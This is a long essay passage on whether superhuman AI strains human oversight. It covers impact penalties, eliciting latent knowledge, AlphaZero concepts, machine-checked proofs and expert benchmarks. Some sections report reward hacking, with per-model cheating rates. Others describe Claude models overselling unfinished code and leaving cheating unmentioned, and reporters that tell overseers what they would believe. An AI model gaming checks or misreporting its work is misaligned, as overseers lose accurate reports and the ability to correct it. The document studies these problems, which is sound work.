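A precise formula doesn't prevent splintering if it stands in for a looser concept. Researchers would like an AI system to do its task without large side effects and without gaining more power than it needs. Both ideas are hard to define, so Alex Turner and colleagues proposed measuring attainable utility, which is how well the system could do at various other goals if it turned to them. Before each action a, the system compares what it could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after doing nothing:

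penalty = (1/N) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Here s is the current situation, N is the number of other goals, and Qᵢ is the score the system could be expected to reach on goal i. The penalty is the average size of the change in these scores, whether up or down.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two such goals and could reach 5 on one and 8 on the other if it waited. Knocking over a shelf would change these to 3 and 8, for a penalty of 1. Taking over the building's controls would raise them to 9 and 12, for a penalty of 4. The formula discourages both causing damage and gaining power, as its designers intended.

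Now suppose the robot builds a second, far more capable robot, which keeps the first robot's prospects at exactly 5 and 8. The penalty is 0, although most people would call a powerful new machine a very large side effect. What the first robot itself can achieve is usually a good guide to how much power its actions create, but here it doesn't reflect the power of the second robot. A designer could change the formula to include anything the robot builds, but would then have to decide whether that covers a program it wrote or a person it persuaded, which the original formula doesn't specify.

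### Three ways to exceed an overseer

All of these problems can arise without a superhuman system. Surgeons, for example, split the concept of death into several without AI. Superhuman skill makes such problems more pressing because a system can create situations that people have never encountered and act on differences they don't notice. But a system can also be superhuman in ways that leave human concepts intact.

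A system can surpass its overseers by doing more work than they can, or by doing it faster. The thousand agents that built an operating system wrote too much code for anyone to read, but a programmer could understand any given line, so the overseers lacked only time. A system can also know more fields than its overseers do, but the developer could hire a specialist to judge each answer.

A system can also use a distinction its overseers lack, which means it responds to a difference between cases that they can't recognize with the tools and time they have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tracing superhuman ability to computing power, new ways of reasoning about existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have. New reasoning may involve a missing distinction, depending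 on whether a person can follow it once they have seen it.

An extrapolation problem arises directly only when overseers lack a distinction. They formed their concepts without it, so they still wouldn't know which side of it to approve if they hired more people with the same concepts. Overseers who are only short of time or specialists can still apply their concepts to each piece of the work, and with more of both they could say what good behavior would be.

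The same problem can arise indirectly when a system's work is too large or too broad for anyone to review as a whole. A hospital scheduling system might make 10,000 small changes a week, each of which a manager would call fair, but which together keep sending patients with unusual symptoms to the back of the line. No reviewer sees enough of the changes to recognize the pattern. Similarly, a chemist may approve the chemistry of a plan and a lawyer its legal side, while the danger comes from the combination. Better sampling or a joint review may reveal the pattern, and the overseers can then judge it with ordinary concepts. If nothing they can do reveals it, the pattern is a distinction they are unable to make.

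### A three-part test

A superhuman skill creates an extrapolation problem for its overseers when three conditions hold for the same output:

1. The output turns on a distinction the overseers lack.
2. Whether people want the output depends on that distinction.
3. No agreed check of outcomes settles the matter.

Each condition rules out many cases. A translation program might choose between two synonyms because of a rhythm that no reader can detect. If readers would be equally happy with either word, the second condition fails and the overseers can ignore the difference. AlphaGo's move 37 fails the third condition because the winner of a Go game is clear.

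Checking an output by its outcome requires data and agreement on which outcomes are better. Doctors may know exactly how long their patients lived and still disagree about whether a longer life in pain was the better result. The outcome also has to be known in time, since one that takes ten years to appear can't help someone who must approve or reject the output today.

The first condition depends on who the overseers are, so a case that meets it now may stop meeting it once they learn the distinction.

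### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a building that protects a diamond. The building's machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the room will show. The owner judges the predicted videos, and the system carries out action sequences whose videos look good.

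The owner can't follow most of these sequences. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The video would look perfect, so the owner would approve the sequence. Yet the predictor must represent the theft somehow, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report facts like the theft.

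An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is plain to see. But two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

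In the easy cases, people believe what is true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues then look for better training data. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result. People might be able to think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives wrong answers, so training will reject it. But training will accept a reporter that imitates an extremely patient observer who checks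 all 100. That reporter will still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, because more time doesn't help an observer who lacks the concept needed to recognize the attack.

People could also use AI to help them learn the missing facts. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it. They compare a stronger version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If explanation takes far more resources, a developer who trains a system only to predict will get one that uses facts its overseers never learn.

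The report also considers penalizing complicated or slow reporters, in the hope that honest translation is simpler and faster than simulating a person. That may be false if the predictor is vastly larger than the human model of the world. The Alignment Research Center also held a prize contest. At one stage it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them, but the winning ideas did not solve the problem. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples, such as a dishonest reporter that passes a consistency test by first checking which predictor it is attached to.

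Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable the model becomes. These counterexamples therefore show that no known method is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often a real reporter would turn into a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists. Other researchers have run experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of models trained to make systematic errors, so that researchers can test whether a method recovers the truth from a model's internal activity when the model's answers are wrong.

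As first described, the vault doesn't pass the three-part test. The attack depends on a fact about transistors that the owner doesn't know, and it corrupts the camera that was supposed to check the outcome. But the owner knows they want a diamond in the room, and their concept of that is still adequate. If they asked whether the diamond was there, an honest "no" would be enough, even if they never understood how the thief did it. Christiano and colleagues chose such cases deliberately and call this the "narrow" version of the problem.

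The concept of a diamond becomes hard to apply if the predictor's model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* presents an older version of this difficulty, in which the task is to write a program that would use unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a simple definition in terms of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but if the program's best theory of physics did not treat atoms as basic objects, someone would have to decide which patterns in that theory count as carbon.

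Christiano and colleagues avoid many such decisions by asking why something looks the same. Suppose a plan involves replacing a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. Philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would plainly be false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. An overseer can reject the plan on that ground alone. Overseers could protect people in the same way by refusing any plan that makes it unclear whether they are still alive or healthy, since something has already gone wrong by then. The harder questions could be left to wiser people in the future.

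This is a strong reply to the argument against waiting, at least for catastrophes, because keeping people safe may require very little concept extrapolation. The reply is weaker for everyday use, because a rule against every unclear case would also exclude some of the unfamiliar work people want from a superhuman system.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If the overseers could learn the distinctions a system uses, the first condition of the test would no longer hold. Chess is a good place to find out whether they can. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. That is some evidence against a complete mismatch between human and machine concepts,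 at least in a game with fixed rules.

Schut and colleagues looked for what was left over. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. At a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers searched for the sparsest vector v that scored the preferred continuation at least as high as an inferior one at every step t:

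minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activity at step t of the preferred and inferior continuations, respectively. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of the entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

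They then filtered the results twice. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. To check for novelty, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

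Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
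| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. Each element was familiar to the grandmaster, but the combination went against the usual principles of material value. Even after seeing the solution, another grandmaster called one idea "very nice" but "hard to spot".

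The results are encouraging but imprecise. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts once, this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves.

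*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study, concludes that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but could grasp. The experiment supports this for some concepts. It can't show that people could grasp most of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers removed nearly all of them before showing any to people. The students were also among the best players in the world, and they still missed about half of the new puzzles.

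A bigger problem for oversight is that the puzzles counted whatever AlphaZero played as the correct answer. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero wins, and the case fails the third condition anyway because chess has an agreed way to check outcomes. In a field without such a check, the same lessons could teach people to agree with the system whether or not it was right.

### How much pressure a concept must withstand

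People who have been taught to recognize a distinction must also decide what to do about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that making such decisions is much of what philosophers do. They propose a definition, try it on unusual cases, and adjust the definition or their judgments until the two fit. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a person who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock. The person's belief is true and justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge, so either the definition or the judgment has to change.

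Carlsmith compares this to out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a trained AI system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. In this comparison, people's existing judgments are the training data, and a new case lies outside them. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how a person extends their moral views, and people may care about doing this their own way even if they can't describe it. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, though that standard doesn't specify which humans they should resemble.

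If he is right, a more capable system can't discover the answer for its overseers the way it might discover a fact about transistors. It could predict what they would conclude after careful thought, but they would have to trust its prediction and its choice of which people to model. Even if ethical questions have objective answers, the overseers have no experiment that would confirm one.

Carlsmith also rejects an older and much more demanding view, that a concept has to withstand any amount of optimization, meaning any amount of searching for whatever scores highest under it. He attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, who argued that people could not even build a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips, because it would search for objects that it counts as paperclips and people do not. Yudkowsky thought that having the machine ask people first wouldn't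 help, because it would find equally strange cases of "ask" and "say yes".

Carlsmith argues that a concept only needs to withstand the optimization that a particular system applies to it. Suppose a concept of honesty misjudges one plan in a million. A system that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a misjudged plan. A system that considers a billion will encounter about 1,000 of them, and if it picks the plan that scores highest, it may well pick one of these. The same concept could therefore be adequate for the first system and useless for the second. Carlsmith adds that it helps if a system follows a rule of honesty while pursuing another goal, instead of trying to be as honest as possible. Even then, a system whose goal conflicts with the rule may find the nearest plan that the rule happens to allow.

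Christiano and colleagues fall between these positions. They want a method that keeps working under any amount of optimization, but only for questions with clear answers. Yudkowsky's standard would also cover questions without clear answers. Carlsmith would require less on both optimization and coverage, since he thinks many borderline cases also matter less.

Carlsmith's standard seems more reasonable for systems that people use for a limited purpose and can correct. It is harder to apply to a jagged system, because the pressure on a concept varies by domain. The same model might search weakly when it plans a long project and very strongly when it looks for a molecule or an argument. A concept that works in planning could fail when the model searches for molecules or arguments. Overseers who see only a clipped score know that the model is above human level, but they can't judge how much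 pressure to expect. Carlsmith would leave the most delicate extensions of human concepts until trustworthy AI can help with them, but he doubts that work on the concept of manipulation can wait.

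## Code and mathematics: superhuman work that can be checked

In mathematics, overseers can often tell whether a superhuman system is right without following its reasoning, because a computer can check the proof. Programmers can run a program and see whether it works. This is a serious objection to the argument against waiting. If a mechanical check can establish whether an output is good, overseers can reward good outputs and reject bad ones without understanding either, and nobody has to extend a human concept first. The objection also applies widely, because training with verifiable rewards helps AI most where such checks exist.

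An overseer may want to know whether a result is correct, whether it is the result people wanted, and whether anyone understands it, but a check may not establish all three. When people did all the work, a correct result was usually also wanted and understood, because a mathematician who proved a theorem had normally chosen it and understood the proof. In 2026 AI produced several results that had some of these properties but not others.

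### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results are very hard to find but very easy to check. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, different inputs then give different outputs however far apart they are, so the map is always reversible.

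On his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives the map in full. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false if two inputs give the same output. When x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, nearly every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). When x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first number is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0), which disproves the conjecture.

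Tao points out that such a map looks unlikely because 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians explained the example only after it was found. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, which gives three inputs with the same output. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction.

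Nobody needed the explanation to accept the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement. Anyone could also compare the map with the conjecture, which mathematicians had written down long before, and see that this was the result people had asked for.

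### What a proof checker guarantees

Most major theorems have no short calculation that confirms them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid that starts at rest to infinite speed in a finite time. The Portuguese-language article *Navier-Stokes* reports that the paper is 166 pages long and that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Translating the argument into a form a computer can read and checking it by computer took only another 17 hours.

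Human referees can take far longer and still fail to verify a proof. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, using hundreds of pages of reasoning and large computer calculations. After years of work, referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check the proof. Mathematicians had therefore reached the limits of human review before AI wrote any proofs, and they responded by building better tools.

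Most of them now use Lean, a programming language developed at Microsoft. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, roughly a description of what a piece of code must produce, and a proof as code that fits the description. A small program called the kernel checks the fit, using a few axioms and fixed rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. An AI system's earlier failed attempts, even thousands of them, don't affect the check.

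An overseer therefore has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but does not have to trust the author. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

These safeguards got their largest test in November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers thin out along the number line, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the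 organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They had first stripped it down to an inert file, in case the original code was malicious, and then run it through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. This verification gives mathematicians excellent grounds for believing the proof.

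### Proving the right statement

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it comes with. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct way to state this is "for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime". If they leave out "greater than N", the pair 3 and 5 works for every N, and the proof takes one line. The checker will accept this proof because the altered statement is true, but the proof doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

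A person must therefore compare the formal statement with the intended one. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, gave this warning about the Riemann proof in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though he was already 98 or 99% certain the proof was right. The comparison was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to supply one. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the proof's statement matched this definition exactly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the 175,187 files.

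Often there is no ready-made formal definition to check a proof against. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) describes the limits that PSI published with the proof. A human reader has to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the conjecture as Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published it. One of the theorems also depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean, and Lean did not check the accompanying paper, which is written in ordinary prose.

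This still leaves the overseer with a much smaller job. A statement and its definitions are usually short compared with the proof, and people can write them using concepts they already have. The system's proof may use ideas nobody has had before, but the overseer only has to understand the statement it proves.

A checker also can't show which theorem was worth proving. Two months after OpenAI's result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Understanding AI calls this result stronger, and it is closer to the question of what fluids do when left alone. Both theorems are correct, but mathematicians can tell which one they care about more because they understand both statements, even though few could have found either proof.

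### Correct but not understood

Experts absorbed the Aaronson-Ambainis proof quickly. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson did not fully understand it but considered it correct, and that PSI had shown it to leading researchers who could explain the result. PSI had held back the announcement until Anthropic's model approached release, which gave these researchers time to study it. Four Stanford researchers who read the proof had proved a special case of the conjecture that August, so they were unusually well prepared.

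The Riemann proof is much further from being understood. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes his warning that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense". His attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that he considered it unreadable. He expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

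Almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true. They wanted a proof because they expected it to require new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao compares what Alpöge and Claude did to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, was more positive. He wrote that proof and understanding had become two quite different things, and that work on the hypothesis could now begin. A certified proof helps with that work because nobody has to worry that a hidden error in the proof will make the work worthless.

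The dispute had started before the Riemann proof. In September, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including him. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they were fit for a textbook. The signatories think AI companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark get the answer without most of this process, and that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could damage the field. *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), in *The Straits Times*, quotes Tao making a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, that insights, collaborations and new targets were lost in solving the problem.

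Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed what they count as understanding, and even as a valid proof. For example, they accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The classification is a good precedent for relying on proofs that are too long for one person, but a weaker one for the Riemann proof, because people had worked out the parts of the classification themselves and could explain them to one another.

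The concept of solving a problem has splintered, in the sense used in the previous section. A correct proof and a new insight used to come together, so it hardly mattered which of them a prize rewarded. It matters now because they can come separately, even in mathematics, the domain with the best mechanical checks. But the mathematicians noticed at once and could say which of the two they valued. A developer who wants more insight could ask people to rate explanations, or test whether students who read a proof can then solve related problems. Either method would be slower and less reliable than checking a proof in Lean.

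### Code that passes its tests

The usual automatic check on a program is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers rely on tests more as AI writes more of their code. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

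Passing every test doesn't guarantee that a program does what people wanted. Suppose a clinic wants exactly one record for each patient, and asks an AI system for a program that removes duplicates. An engineer writes three tests:

| Records entered | Records that should remain |
|---|---|
| Maria Garcia, born May 4, 1980, entered twice | 1 |
| Maria Garcia and Ana Lopez, both born May 4, 1980 | 2 |
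| Maria Garcia, born May 4, 1980, and Maria Garcia, born June 9, 1991 | 2 |

The system writes a program that passes all three tests by merging any two records with the same name and date of birth. But suppose the clinic has 500 patients called Maria Garcia, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. They form 124,750 pairs, and there are about 29,220 possible dates, so roughly four pairs will share a date of birth by chance. The program merges each of these pairs into a single record, and a doctor may then prescribe a drug to one woman based on the other's allergies.

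Replacing the tests with a proof would not solve this. The engineer might ask for a proof that no two records in the cleaned file share both a name and a date of birth. The program has this property for every possible file, whereas the tests covered only three. But the clinic wanted one record per person, which is a different property. A program that deleted every record would also satisfy the engineer's specification. Adding a requirement that every name and birth date survive would rule out the empty file, but the original program would still merge the two women.

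### Passing the check without doing the task

The mistake in the clinic's program was unintentional, but a system can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to do this in training, when the reward depends on the check and not on the task itself.

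Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, shows that cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). All of these companies train capable models, so a skilled model evidently doesn't have to cheat often.

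If 1,000 copies of each model each had one opportunity to cheat like those in the scenarios, and cheated at the rates in Gray Swan's tests, about 8 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat, compared with 41 of Fable 5.2 and 509 of Grok 4.7. Gray Swan notes that agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work, so even the low rates add up.

A benchmark also counts only the cheating its designers can recognize. The US standards agency NIST looked for agents that had solved evaluation tasks using information they weren't supposed to have. People confirmed each successful case it reported, but NIST cautions that its review tool may have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to examine models' reasoning and actions during its evaluations, and it also treats its figures as lower bounds. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that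 models cheat less or that they cheat in ways that are harder to detect, though the large gaps between models suggest that at least some of the progress is real.

AI models can also misrepresent their work without cheating outright. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research described months of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while reporting that they had finished, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check automatically.

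In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan, then added asynchronous versions of most functions. But the program kept using the old versions, and the model implemented none of the interruptions. All the existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model presented the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

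He tried using other copies of the model as reviewers. This helped, but they sometimes believed the first model's account of its work and credited it with something it hadn't achieved, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated also tended to achieve less but look better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. On another project, he asked a model to combine several approaches to a problem. It did not clearly tell him that one approach's excellent score came from cheating, and he wasted time refining the combination. When he asked, the model again acknowledged the cheating immediately.

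Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience of pushing models close to their limits, and Anthropic has since replaced those models. He gave a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and Gray Swan's lowest rates are consistent with that. But he thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automatic checks are useless. If he is right, developers will fix the failures they can measure first, so overseers will see scores improve while the remaining failures are the ones they are worst at detecting.

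### Do these cases create an extrapolation problem?

A machine-checked proof may well depend on ideas that nobody has, and people care whether it is valid, so it can meet the first two conditions of the three-part test. But it fails the third, because the checker settles whether it is valid. The objection succeeds here because overseers can reward correct proofs of statements they understand, however far the system surpasses them, without anyone first solving a problem in philosophy. Mathematics is strong evidence that AI surpasses its overseers in some domains before others, but it doesn't show that the overseers' concepts then become inadequate.

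The dispute over understanding doesn't meet the test either, for a different reason. No automatic check can measure understanding, but mathematicians already have the relevant distinction, because they know which proofs they understand and which they don't. The case would be harder if a system produced explanations that satisfied every reader but were subtly wrong, though mathematicians could ask for an explanation's key claims in Lean too.

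Most of the failures in code also involve distinctions people can easily make. The clinic's staff would see the mistake as soon as someone showed them two patients called Maria Garcia, and Greenblatt learned that the conversion was incomplete by asking one direct question. The overseers in these cases lacked time, attention or an honest report. Such failures can do a lot of damage, especially if nobody knows which question to ask, as in Leike's trial with people who couldn't program. But more reviewers, better specifications and more honest models would fix them without any change to human concepts.

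Some software is harder to judge because the effects of its design appear late. An AI system might organize a large program in a way no engineer would have chosen, for reasons none of them can follow. If the design is bad, they may find out only years later, when they try to change the program. Tests run today would not show whether the design is good, so all three conditions could hold until the engineers either learned to judge such designs or saw the results.

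Other software depends on a judgment from another field. Suppose the clinic next asks for a program that decides which patients a doctor should see first. Tests can confirm that it sorts patients by their urgency scores, and a proof can guarantee that it never drops a patient from the list, but neither can establish that the scores reflect how urgently each person needs care. The overseers would have to judge the scores on medical grounds, with no equivalent of Lean to check them.

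## Chemistry, biology and medicine: expert answers that overseers cannot easily check

Overseers have to rely on specialists, on experiments, or on what eventually happens to patients to check a laboratory procedure or a medical recommendation, because no program can check these the way Lean checks a proof. AI systems already answer many written questions in these fields better than specialists do, although they are much worse at complete research projects. Developers who train such a system need someone who can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and that person may know less than the system does.

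### Written questions

ChemBench is a large set of chemistry questions that researchers have given to both language models and chemists. According to R&D World's summary of the 2026 AI Index, leading models outperform the chemists "on average". The summary omits the chemists' time limits and tools. As with GPQA, averaging over many specialties favors a model's broad knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a model beats chemists in their own specialties.

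The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to showing this for virology. It covers practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own sub-areas. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

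The virologists are probably better than their raw scores suggest. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the answer must identify all the true ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images. Suppose a question has six statements and a single mistake loses the mark. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 21% of these questions right (0.77⁶ ≈ 0.21). Someone who is right 89% of the time gets about 50%, so a modest advantage on each statement can more than double the score.

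Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models with experts on more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology. The experts, who had PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models' scores were up to 60% higher than the experts', which in biology means a score of about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%.

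AISI's report does not give the experts' time limits or tools. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still validating that method. Its laboratory tests are stronger evidence. AISI had models write step-by-step procedures for experiments, then tried some in a real laboratory and confirmed that those were feasible.

Another test of troubleshooting gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes questions in which a serious error has been added to a published laboratory procedure. The test-taker is told what went wrong and has to suggest a fix. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the group's consensus answers scored 54%, while every model OpenAI tested scored below both. Yet the same models all beat the human average of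 40% on separate virology problems. In August 2025, whether AI was superhuman at troubleshooting depended on who had written the questions. The 12-point gap between the median scientist and the group suggests that the virologists would have done better working with colleagues.

### Diagnosis in simulated consultations

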